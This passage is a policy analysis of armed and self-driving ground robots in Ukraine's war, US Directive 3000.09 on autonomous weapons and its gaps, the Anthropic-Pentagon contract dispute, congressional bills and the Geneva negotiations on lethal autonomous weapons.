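| 28 armed robots attack near Lyman, reported November 2026 | Remote operators | Not reported | Remote operators | Not reported | Russian drones stopped the robots |

The missing entries are mostly about identification, the hardest part of the decision to use force. Units readily publish gun calibres and robot numbers but say little about how anyone established who was in front of the robots.

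### Forty-five days at a crossroads

The robot at the crossroads was a Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, which NC13 used in place of an infantry team. A corps spokesperson told Washington Technology that drones monitored the area from above and sent back information. "Once a threat was confirmed," the spokesperson said, the operator received a signal and opened fire.

So the gunner depended on another crew to find the enemy, much as the Patriot command centre in 2003 depended on its batteries. But drone video can show a man with a rifle rather than just a symbol, so a gunner who sees the same video has some basis for disagreeing with that crew.

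Zinkevych says in Business Insider's *A Ukrainian unit told us how its lone gun-toting robot fought off* that the robot's main purpose was to damage and suppress the enemy. Suppressive fire keeps soldiers from moving, whether or not it hits them. A gunner who knows that enemy soldiers are in a treeline can suppress it without identifying each figure. That may be good enough where no civilians remain, but it would be reckless on an inhabited street.

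The robot was in position for only part of the 45 days. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, it drove forward each day and withdrew to cover each evening. Business Insider reports that it served at several positions, at the request of a local command post. Every two days it left for maintenance by a crew sheltering about 4 kilometres from the front. The maintenance took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought spare batteries with its own money. The drones overhead must have kept watch alone while the robot was away.

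The accounts also differ on how the Russians responded. Nasha Niva reports that they never hit the robot and never realized they were fighting a machine. UNITED24 Media mentions several failed attempts to destroy it. Both could be true if the Russians fired at the gun without knowing that a robot carried it.

Even the mission's date is uncertain. Business Insider puts it in December 2025 and Washington Technology in the summer. Zinkevych told Tucha that it came before the unit's robotic assault, and the Kyiv Independent (2025) reports that the brigade published footage of that assault on 9 July, so the summer date seems more likely. The confusion may have arisen because the corps released its video of the machine-gun robot in December, as ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025) shows.

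Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* traces the story to an interview that Zinkevych gave to DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer. Later reports add detail from the same unit and its parent corps. The claim that a robot replaced an infantry post for weeks is plausible, but it comes without a count of attacks, shots or mistaken alarms.

### Surrendering to a robot

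In summer 2025, NC13 attacked a position in the Kharkiv region that had already withstood two assaults by neighbouring units, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Varenikova describes the attack from video. Each robot carried about 30 kilograms of explosives. An aerial drone dropped a bomb to help clear the way, and one robot drove in and blew up while the others held back.

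As another robot approached the wrecked dugout, the Russians raised a piece of cardboard above the trench with a message saying they wanted to surrender. The Ukrainians saw it through a drone's camera and spared the survivors. Aerial drones then guided two men to the Ukrainian lines, where the brigade told Gwara Media that soldiers took them prisoner "as per regulations".

"The position was taken without a single shot being fired," Zinkevych told CNN in Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko's *‘Robots don’t bleed’*. This makes more sense in *Inside Ukraine’s robot war revolution*, where he says it of the infantry group that entered after the bombing and explosion. Although robots forced the surrender, people still had to occupy the ground.

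The robot at the dugout could not have accepted the surrender by itself, because it could only explode or stay where it was. It could not search a prisoner or tell him where to walk. The two men lived because someone watching the trench from above understood the cardboard sign and could still reach the operator of the approaching robot. Current software could probably read the sign, but it would have more trouble judging whether everyone in the dugout meant to surrender, or whether a man who dropped the sign to climb out had changed his mind.

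Ukraine had prepared for part of this problem. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* describes a programme called "I Want to Live", which uses aerial drones to collect surrendering soldiers. A Russian soldier can arrange a time by text message, wait for the drone and follow it with his hands raised. Ukraine's armed forces have published video instructions. Because the drone crew knows whom to expect and what he will do, it has much less to infer from the picture. Soldiers surprised by an explosive robot have made no such arrangement, and they have perhaps a minute to find cardboard for a sign.

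In February 2026, Russian soldiers in Kupiansk were using a thick-walled school as an ammunition store and a base for a drone team, and had hung nets over the windows to keep Ukrainian drones out. Lieutenant Andrii Kopach of the Khartiia corps told Varenikova that he sent ground robots through a snowstorm at night to attack the school. One fired rockets to drive the Russians from the windows. Two more detonated in or near the building, which collapsed with at least nine soldiers inside. One soldier crawled out, and an aerial drone killed him.

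Kopach does not say whether the man could still fight or was trying to surrender, which are the most important facts for judging that last strike. The drone's operator may not have been able to tell much from a small camera's picture in a snowstorm.

### The buildings near Dobropillya

In the Dobropillya operation, a squad of five Russians slipped behind Ukrainian lines and took up position in a few small buildings north of the town, in the Donetsk region. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that they thought the Ukrainians did not know they were there and assumed any counterattack would begin with rifle fire from nearby troops. Instead, operators killed all five using three aerial drones and two ground robots with large-calibre machine guns.

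Noone does not explain how the Ukrainians knew who was in the buildings. Identifying them matters more here than at the dugout near Kharkiv, which was part of a known Russian position. People in houses on one's own side of the front may be infiltrators, residents or lost friendly soldiers. The men doing push-ups on the hill in Arkin's time nearly died because everyone had agreed that no friendly troops were there.

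The operators may have had good evidence. Three aerial drones could have followed the squad for hours, and the robots' operators had no need to rush. An infantry patrol checking the same buildings would have had to walk up to them under threat of close-range fire. If the operators used the extra time to look carefully, their identification may have been better than a patrol's. The published information about the attack is not enough to tell whether it was.

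The squad had no chance to surrender, but the law did not require the Ukrainians to offer one. The operators could lawfully attack without warning once they had properly identified the men as enemy soldiers.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

The largest of the four attacks failed. The 3rd Army Corps sent 28 robots and no infantry against Russian positions near the Chornyi Zherebets river, in the Lyman area. *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* (2026) ("The first assault in history using only robots"), from the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, reports that 18 of the robots carried two anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers with a range of up to 2,200 metres, and eight carried explosives to detonate in the trenches.

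Russian sources say Russian forces stopped the robots with bombs dropped from the air and large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into the target using an onboard camera. The first public evidence of the battle came from Russian posts, which called it the biggest fight with ground robots yet caught on camera. Igal Levin, an Israeli military commentator, noticed the battle in these posts. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also concludes that the Russian drones won, but thinks the defeat will matter little because Ukraine is building tens of thousands of ground robots.

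24 Канал calls the attack a success of another kind because no Ukrainian infantry took part and none died. That is true, and it matters to the soldiers who stayed behind. But the attack went badly as a test of whether robots can take ground. Varenikova notes that ground robots are slower and easier to see than small aerial drones. Better targeting software would not have changed that.

The article does not say how many people controlled the 28 robots. At two soldiers per robot, as in the American trials, the attack would have needed 56, plus the crews of any drones overhead. The operators would also have had to keep the 18 robots with launchers from firing across one another's paths. Coordinating that many vehicles by voice and joystick is an obvious task to give to software, even if a person still decides on every shot.

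Russia also uses ground robots, mostly for the same dull and dangerous jobs. *Inside Ukraine's robot war revolution* mentions supply, evacuation and occasional attacks, and Ryan notes that Russian forces have turned old tanks into remote-controlled bombs. These sources contain too little evidence to show whether Russian commanders delegate more to their machines than Ukrainian commanders do.

### Software takes the wheel

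Ukrainian units have begun to delegate driving to ground robots. In the clearest case, the Lava regiment of the Khartiia corps ran a supply mission near Kharkiv with a robot that drove itself for 93% of a 20-kilometre route. An operator took over for one stretch of 1.4 kilometres, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026), published on 28 October. Mukhina's *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (2026), published a month later, seems to describe the same drive.

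The method is simpler than that of the American off-road software, which has to assess unfamiliar ground as it goes. A scout robot first travels the route and scans it with a laser. Software turns the scan into a three-dimensional model, which the supply robot uses to follow the route. The supply robot's cameras detect the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software steers around the obstacles. The operator can change the route and set a speed for each section.

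This suits supply work, because a robot may make the same trip night after night. But something has to drive the route first, and the front may have changed by the next run. The cameras might catch a new crater but miss a mine laid since the scan. The software handled mines and Russian drones worst, but Mukhina reports that the crew, freed from steering, could watch for both.

Kopach, who now commands Lava's ground robot battalion, says the operator becomes a dispatcher instead of a driver. He wants one operator to supervise several vehicles and hopes to use the system next for evacuating the wounded. The 1.4 kilometres are a small example of re-delegation in the field, because a person took back the driving for a difficult stretch and then returned it to the system. But the robot was carrying supplies, and a bad handover would have meant losing a vehicle.

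According to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026), soldiers of the Achilles brigade used the AI KIT, a self-driving module made by the Ukrainian company Tencore, on a 17-hour combat mission in late August. The module looks for a passable route or for tracks left by other vehicles, and follows preset rules about when to continue and what to do if it cannot. At night it uses a thermal camera.

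Tencore calls this the world's first military operation with AI-controlled ground vehicles. Katola (2026) notes in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* that the company had said only that it was "maybe" the first in an interview published on 11 November, and had not named a unit. Lava's supporters also claimed a first. h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026) lists five Ukrainian reports of Lava's mission, one of which called it a first in history, but the news came from the regiment itself. Which mission came first matters less than the missing figures. Lava gave a distance and the length of the stretch driven manually, while Militarnyi's account of the Tencore mission gives only its duration.

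The AI KIT shows why driving is easier to delegate than shooting. Its software treats a fallen tree and a damaged vehicle alike because it only has to determine how big the object is and whether it blocks the path. A gunner looking at the same vehicle has to know whose it is, whether anyone is inside, and whether they are still fighting.

### Jamming and the shortage of operators

Remote control depends on a signal, which the Russians try hard to block. Ordinary radio links are easy to jam. Noone reports that Starlink, the satellite internet service, has let Ukrainian operators keep reliable contact for much longer, partly because it switches quickly between frequencies. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink was "not impervious" to jamming but had made operations like the one near Dobropillya possible.

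Starlink has given Ukraine an advantage since February 2026, when the company blocked Russian military use of its terminals. Russia's existing jammers are expensive and the size of a truck, and Ukrainian drones keep destroying them. Russia is therefore working with China on other ways to block the signal. If they find a cheap method, thousands of remote-controlled robots could become much less useful at once.

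An army that relies on a private satellite service can also lose its link without any jamming. In October, h.ua headlines reported limits on Starshield, the military counterpart of Starlink. Zelensky said the limits had stopped 2,000 Bars drones, and the Pentagon said it had not ordered the limits. The Bars is an aerial weapon, but a ground robot on the same network would face the same risk. In the Kupiansk attack, the operators sat in a city far from the front and sent video and commands through relays. The distance kept them safe, but each relay added another point where the link could fail.

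The obvious solution is software that can drive without a signal. Tencore says it is still working on letting robots continue without operator input, communications or GPS, and that this is the capability it lacks for most of the missions customers request. Militarnyi's *Farsight Vision Presents Navigation Module for UGVs That Operates Without GPS* (2026) reports that another company, Farsight Vision, has announced a navigation module that works without GPS. Tollast expects the Ukrainians to "probably crack the problem at scale", but even the latest machine vision struggles with the churned ground between the lines.

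The other pressure is a lack of trained people. A Ukrainian official told Washington Technology that planning and running a ground mission is much harder than flying a drone because there are so many more obstacles, and called it a "misconception" that any drone pilot can simply do it. The 3rd Assault Brigade opened a school for ground robot operators in 2025.

One unit's figures allow a rough estimate of the labour needed to steer the robots. The Lowy Institute quotes a soldier whose unit used one robot for 18 trips in a month, with 88.5 hours on the move, or almost five hours a trip. That robot may not be typical, but if all 25,143 missions in August had taken as long, steering them would have required about 124,000 hours, the work of some 620 people at 200 hours a month each. This estimate excludes planning, repairs and the drone crews who watch overhead. If each operator could supervise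 three self-driving robots, the steering would need about 207 people.

Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, has argued that ground robots could cut the infantry needed at the front by up to 30% by the end of 2026, and eventually by up to 80%. The Lowy Institute gives no method for his forecasts. Such cuts would be easier to achieve if the army did not have to train a new driver for every robot that replaced a rifleman.

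### Who may open fire

Ukrainian officials reject the same solution for weapons. One told Washington Technology that "everything that happens in war must be controlled and coordinated by a soldier". In the same article, the defence analyst Olena Kryzhanivska said that letting ground robots decide to strike and kill would be "a very dangerous development" because Ukrainian forces are fighting in places where children and old people still live.

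This is a strong reason for Ukraine in particular, since the civilians at risk are mostly its own. But it is also a statement of policy, and official ambitions favour more automation. When the military launched a competition for new robot designs in 2026, its main aim, according to the announcement Noone quotes, was to maximise "the automation of the front lines". This could mean automating only supply and driving, but the quoted aim does not limit it to those tasks.

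Much less is publicly known about the robots' aiming software than about their driving software. The Droid's turret is remote-controlled, and DevDroid says that artificial intelligence can set the vehicle's course. Business Insider found it unclear to what extent the robot could move or fight by itself. An aid that keeps the gun on a target the operator has picked would leave the choice of target with a person, whereas an automatic turret could search for its own targets. None of the four operations is known to have used such a turret. According to Noone, full autonomy is increasingly common in the air on both sides.

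The ban on machines that decide to kill may be hardest to apply to explosive robots. 24 Канал reports that large drones drop such robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines, and that the robots then begin moving "autonomously" to their assigned targets. This may mean only that they travel under their own power while an operator steers. But the site also recommends AI or fibre-optic control as protection against jamming. A fibre-optic cable keeps a person in charge as long as it stays intact, whereas AI can let the robot continue after the person has lost contact.

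Suppose an operator chooses a dugout as the target, and jamming cuts the link when the robot is 300 metres away. At 5 kilometres an hour, the robot needs another 3.6 minutes to arrive, and nobody can call it back during that time. If the soldiers in the dugout hold up a piece of cardboard, as the two Russians near Kharkiv did, the robot will treat it as an obstacle or ignore it. An officer could still truthfully say that the machine made no decision to kill, because a person selected the target and the software only had to drive.

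## US Directive 3000.09

An American officer could make the same claim about a jammed explosive robot and still comply with the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a robot that attacks only the dugout its operator chose is a semi-autonomous weapon, in the same category as a missile that homes in on its target after launch. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the directive in November 2012. The Pentagon made small changes in 2017 and reissued it in January 2023. It is an internal order, so the executive branch can rewrite it without Congress.

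The directive covers the design, testing, purchase and use of weapons with autonomous functions. It excludes unarmed vehicles, such as the supply robots that make up most of Ukraine's fleet, and mines, as well as munitions that an operator guides by hand. An explosive robot that someone steers by cable all the way into a trench arguably counts as a hand-guided munition.

### Who has to approve a shot

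The Department of Defense directive's central rule requires designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because the rule includes commanders, that judgment can come hours before the weapon fires, when a commander decides to send it. The directive does not define "appropriate".

Many people believe that US policy requires a human to approve each shot, and officials have encouraged this belief. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a Defense Department official cites the directive as maintaining that "a human operator has always been in the loop".

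The directive sets out how the Pentagon may approve autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. It does not require a person to approve every shot, since no such weapon could meet that requirement, and the phrase "in the loop" does not appear in it. A primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that human judgement in the directive means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it.

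The official's statement is defensible in a looser sense, because someone always decides to launch the weapon. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, argues that a human is always in the loop if the loop is taken to start early enough. But most people who hear "in the loop" will picture a soldier looking at the target just before the shot, which the directive does not require.

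### Three ground robots

The directive treats the following robots differently, even if they have the same tracks, camera and gun.

| Robot | Who selects the target | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator aims and fires the gun by remote control | The operator | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| The robot attacks only vehicles that an operator has marked | The operator | Semi-autonomous | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
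| The robot attacks any tank inside a box on the map | The robot | Autonomous | Yes, before development and again before fielding |

Once an operator has marked vehicles as targets, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still allows the software to track them, put them in order of priority and decide when to fire. Suppose an operator marks four vehicles at 09.00 and they drive behind a wood. The robot may fire at each one as it comes out, perhaps at 09.12. So even in this more restrictive category, nobody has to approve each shot or check whether a bus has pulled up beside the third vehicle in the meantime.

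Under the directive, an operator who draws a box around the area where a weapon may engage targets has not selected the tanks inside it. Any group an operator selects must be discrete, and a type of target, such as a model of tank, does not count. Making the box smaller makes the weapon safer but does not change its category under the directive.

The same robot could be classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on what the operator orders it to do. If a drone crew has just counted five tanks and the operator orders the robot to attack those five, the robot is semi-autonomous, provided it can tell them from a sixth tank that arrives later. An observer may find it hard to tell which category applies, because the same software might fire the same rounds at the same vehicles in either case.

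### Duties of the people involved

Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. At the bridge, this duty would apply to the captain who permits the robot to fire, the lieutenant who gives it a task and the gunner at the screen. The directive does not divide the blame among them if the robot hits the wrong target.

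The armed services must certify that operators are trained, and the training must cover what the weapon can't do, including when an enemy interferes with it. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs by itself. The tactical director near Karbala in 2003 apparently didn't know this.

Senior regional commanders must use a weapon in the way the Pentagon tested and approved it. They must also ensure that nobody modifies a weapon for a use that requires senior approval without first getting that approval. A captain therefore needs that approval before selecting a menu setting that lets a robot restricted to marked vehicles attack any tank.

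### Time, place and lost link

The directive requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum for either limit, so engagements over two days across a province would satisfy this rule if the commander intended that and the weapon stayed within those limits.

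The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be unable to select new targets by themselves when communications failed. The 2023 version has no separate clause for lost communications. It lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure" and directs designers to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures, but adds that this does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets.

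Most of the old rule survives indirectly. If the marked-vehicles robot began choosing its own targets whenever it lost contact, it would have an autonomous mode and would need senior review. But the directive does not forbid reviewers to approve a version of the any-tank robot that keeps attacking tanks after the link fails. If that robot could not finish within its limits, it would have to stop, because it could not contact an operator.

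A weapon is classed as operator-supervised because of its design, so it would keep that label, and any exemption that comes with it, even while jamming prevented anyone from stopping it.

### Testing

The directive requires realistic tests of weapons against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour, and after a software change they must check that critical safety features still work. The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" rather than setting a pass mark, and the standard rises with the harm a mistake could do.

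The directive also requires the services to watch for changes in the operating environment that make new tests necessary. For example, if a robot passed its tests on a range full of tanks, the services would have to test how it performs on a country road, where real targets are rarer.

Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly to correct faults found in the field. If the enemy starts painting its lorries to fool the detector, a unit will want the software fixed that evening, but retesting it properly may take weeks.

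### The senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Early research needs no such approval, as Breaking Defense points out.

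At the first review, the officials check whether the design leaves room for human judgement, keeps to its limits and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require test plans and a preliminary legal review. At the second review, they check that the tests, the training and the full legal review have taken place. A weapon they have already approved must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially.

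The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this review, though not from testing or legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fire only at objects;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against objects;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

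The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could matter for ground robots. Russian drones reportedly stopped the 28 robots near Lyman, so an army has good reason to fit its robots with turrets that shoot down drones automatically. Such a turret could skip the senior review as long as an operator could stop it. A turret that fired at soldiers carrying rocket launchers would still need the review, because the exemption covers only objects as targets. But the exemption applies wherever the robot is, even in a village, where rounds that miss a drone could land among residents.

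A new air-defence system like Patriot could also qualify for an exemption, despite the shootdowns of 2003. Defenders of the exemption can argue that armies have used such systems for decades and know their faults, and that a working missile defence saves lives. The shortage of time in battle is a weaker argument, because the reviews take place long before the fighting.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since enacted a provision on notification when the Pentagon grants a waiver, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

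It is hard to tell how the review has worked in practice. Before the 2023 update, Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process (FedScoop, *Pentagon's autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*). When reporters asked later in 2023 whether any weapon had gone through it, the Pentagon did not answer (DefenseScoop, 2023).

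Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review. The review may also have discouraged people from proposing one. Lawfare describes confusion inside the department about its scope and purpose, and some leaders saw it as a barrier to autonomous weapons in general. A programme manager who believed that could have kept a weapon semi-autonomous to avoid the review, and the directive would then have restrained the military without anyone rejecting a weapon.

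### Flexible or vague

Horowitz told reporters that the 2023 version was "not a major policy change" and did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). He later told NOTUS that its drafters had meant it to adapt to new technologies. The argument for a flexible word like "appropriate" is that the right amount of human judgement depends on the situation, since a rule that allows enough autonomy for missile defence would be dangerous for a robot beside a village street.

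Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that neither version makes clear what level of judgement is appropriate or who determines it. The group also noticed that the Pentagon had replaced "shall" with "will", which sounds less like an obligation. A Pentagon official attributed the change to the department's style guide.

The directive only partly settles who decides what is "appropriate". Three named officials decide for weapons that need senior review, while decisions about exempt weapons are made through the ordinary purchasing system. In both cases, the public usually doesn't learn what the officials considered appropriate, so outsiders can't work out the word's meaning from past decisions. Courts gradually give vague legal terms a meaning by publishing judgments. The Pentagon could do something similar by publishing unclassified summaries of its decisions, while keeping the directive's flexible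 wording.

Deveraux makes a different criticism, that the directive goes into detail about developing autonomous weapons but gives little guidance to the officer who has to use one. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had published principles for the combat use of such weapons in 2021. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to stop concentrating on what an operator can do after activating the weapon, and to define human judgement across the whole engagement process. The monograph groups the necessary rules under certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

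If the scheme were applied to the any-tank robot at the bridge, the captain and the planning staff might first have to qualify on the weapon. They would then plan the attack as they would any lawful use of a destructive munition. They would have to follow a checklist and set restrictions for this mission, such as tanks only, one field and ten minutes. If the robot hit a bus, the unit would have to report and investigate the incident, and the findings would go to everyone who builds or uses the weapon. Deveraux suggests a database like the one the military keeps for aviation accidents.

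This would give the captain much more to go on than the directive does. The weak point is Deveraux's view that proper planning by a certified staff satisfies the requirement for appropriate judgement. A plan can't detect people walking into the field four minutes after the captain gave permission. An artillery officer can't call back a shell either, but a shell lands soon after firing, at a place someone chose, while the robot keeps choosing targets for as long as its orders last. Much therefore depends on how short that period is, and Deveraux prefers to leave most restrictions to the planners of each operation.

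Deveraux also warns against reserving the decision to launch for unnecessarily senior commanders. The restrictions on Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns support this. A captain near the field will often know more about it than a general, but may also be tired, under fire and keen to have the robot's help.

*Hands on the Trigger*, a paper from April 2026, proposes that Congress set a minimum level of human involvement by statute, which a new defense secretary could not lower alone. The right minimum is hard to choose. Requiring a person to select every target would ban both the any-tank robot and Patriot's automatic mode, while requiring a person only to authorise every mission would allow both and add little to current policy. Congress could set different minimums for firing at missiles and firing where people live, but it would then have to spell out the distinctions that the Pentagon avoided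 by using the word "appropriate".

### The dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to hold the Pentagon to a stricter limit than the directive sets. On 9 January, Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and in domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon rejected the company's conditions on 27 February. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the measures the Pentagon took against Anthropic in February and March as unprecedented and coercive.

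Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because removing a condition from a contract does not approve a weapon. A Claude-controlled gun that chose its own targets would still need senior review unless an exemption or waiver applied. However, without the contract condition, the remaining limit is one the Pentagon can change by itself.

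The Pentagon argues that the government and its commanders, who answer to voters and courts, should decide which lawful weapons the country uses. There is also a practical concern that a company could disable or degrade an AI system that troops depend on. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders agencies to ensure that no company can do so. Zelensky's complaint about the limits on Starshield shows why an army might insist on this. But an army can still look elsewhere if a company refuses a use before signing the contract, unlike when a company cuts off service during a battle.

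The dispute concerned weapons that choose their own targets, but the military was already using AI earlier in the targeting process. NOTUS reports that Claude helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many teams would have been working at once. Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility, though NOTUS does not report that an AI picked the school.

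Software that recommends targets to people can fall outside Directive 3000.09, which covers only weapons. Because a person approves the strike, the weapon itself may be semi-autonomous or have no autonomy. Under the conditions the Patriot crews faced, that approval may be a weak safeguard. CSIS proposes closing this gap by treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system.

### The overdue revision

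Trump's June memorandum set a deadline of 3 September for the updated directive. After that, the Pentagon has to review the directive every year. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and for reliable, controllable systems, but does not specify what should happen to the rule on human judgement or to the senior review.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that an accident could cost the United States its bases or overflight rights in an allied country. An enemy might even cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon that the Pentagon had fielded in haste. Horowitz was less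 concerned about the update, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. Soldiers don't want a robot that shoots at them, but they have less direct reason to notice when its errors harm strangers.

No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The 2023 text is therefore still the best guide to US policy, though the memorandum also ordered a classified annex. The Pentagon has disclosed so little about individual reviews that outsiders can't tell whether it has used the waiver.

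### Bills in Congress

Congress may write some of the directive into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence act, based largely on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. According to Liang, the draft would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and make the existing review process a legal requirement. It would also require weapons to have:

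- a way for human operators to supervise them;
- a way to intervene or end an engagement;
- a fail-safe that enables manual control;
- enough monitoring data for the people in control;
- records of the data and logic behind target selection.

Taken literally, this would rule out designing a weapon that nobody can supervise, which the directive permits after review. It would not require anyone to approve each shot. The list consists mostly of equipment, and a weapon can have a stop button without anyone watching to press it. NOTUS also notes that the bill does not detail what human judgement would look like. It is also unclear how a fail-safe for manual control would help a robot in a gully with no signal.

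The draft would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, much as Deveraux suggests for accidents. Near misses are especially useful to record because they are far more common than disasters. A shared record of Patriot's false tracks might have warned other batteries in 2003. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration proposed to cut by two thirds.

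The committee still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology. The only outright ban Liang describes is on using AI or autonomy to decide on a nuclear launch. Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), sets design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

The House committee's looser version directed the Pentagon to update its directive considering many of the same issues, but left most of the details to the department. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and on 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text combining the two chambers' work. Until an act becomes law, the rule on human judgement remains the Pentagon's own policy.

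### A new command

On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a schedule dated 30 November. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January and to have the command begin operating by 1 October 2027. The new command needs authorisation from Congress. If that does not come, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers, according to the memo.

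The command is meant to have some of the powers of an armed service, such as influence over what the military buys. The 2023 directive partly separates buyers from users. The services and a few other bodies design the weapons, certify the operators and submit autonomous weapons for review, while regional commanders must stay within the limits the reviewers approved. A command that did both jobs could quickly pass on what soldiers learn in the field to the engineers who write the software. It would also judge the limits of weapons it had promised to deliver fast and in large numbers. The directive does not name such a command among the bodies that must train operators and submit weapons for review, so the revision would have to settle which of those duties the command takes on.

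## International law and the Geneva negotiations

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American military. Governments have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva for twelve years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states and separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to work out, by consensus, the elements of a new instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

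Governments at the talks agree that the law of war applies to these weapons. They disagree about whether that law is enough, and about how much of the legal judgement required for an attack a commander may complete before switching the weapon on.

### The draft text

The Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The 18 December version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This includes a robot that attacks any tank in a field, even if a captain specified tanks as the target type beforehand.

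On the day the group adopted its report, in den Bosch explained which weapons the definition covers. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that a weapon meets the definition if the system chooses for itself among a class of targets, but not if the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified a particular formation themselves. The US directive distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons in nearly the same way.

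The December draft forbids using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, states should require a human to assess the legal obligations within a responsible chain of command. They should also prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. An armed version of the evacuation vehicle that exceeded its time limit when the radio failed would probably break that rule.

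The draft also suggests limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. It gives no figures, so the table below is only an illustration. The table compares a robot in a village with the same robot in an empty defensive zone. The zone is a strip of farmland that the army has evacuated and fenced off, and where it expects a tank attack.

| Limit | In the village | In the empty zone |
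|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Tanks only, and none parked beside a house | Tanks and other armoured vehicles |
| Duration | A minute or two, while someone watches the street | Several hours, until the next check of the fence |
| Area | One stretch of road with no houses in the line of fire | The whole strip, less a margin for errors in position |
| Number of engagements | One, followed by a new human decision | Several, depending on the size of the expected attack |
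| Shutting it off | A person must be able to stop it at any moment | A timer may be enough |

These limits still allow useful delegation in the empty zone, but in the village they leave the robot so little to decide that the army might as well have a gunner fire the weapon.

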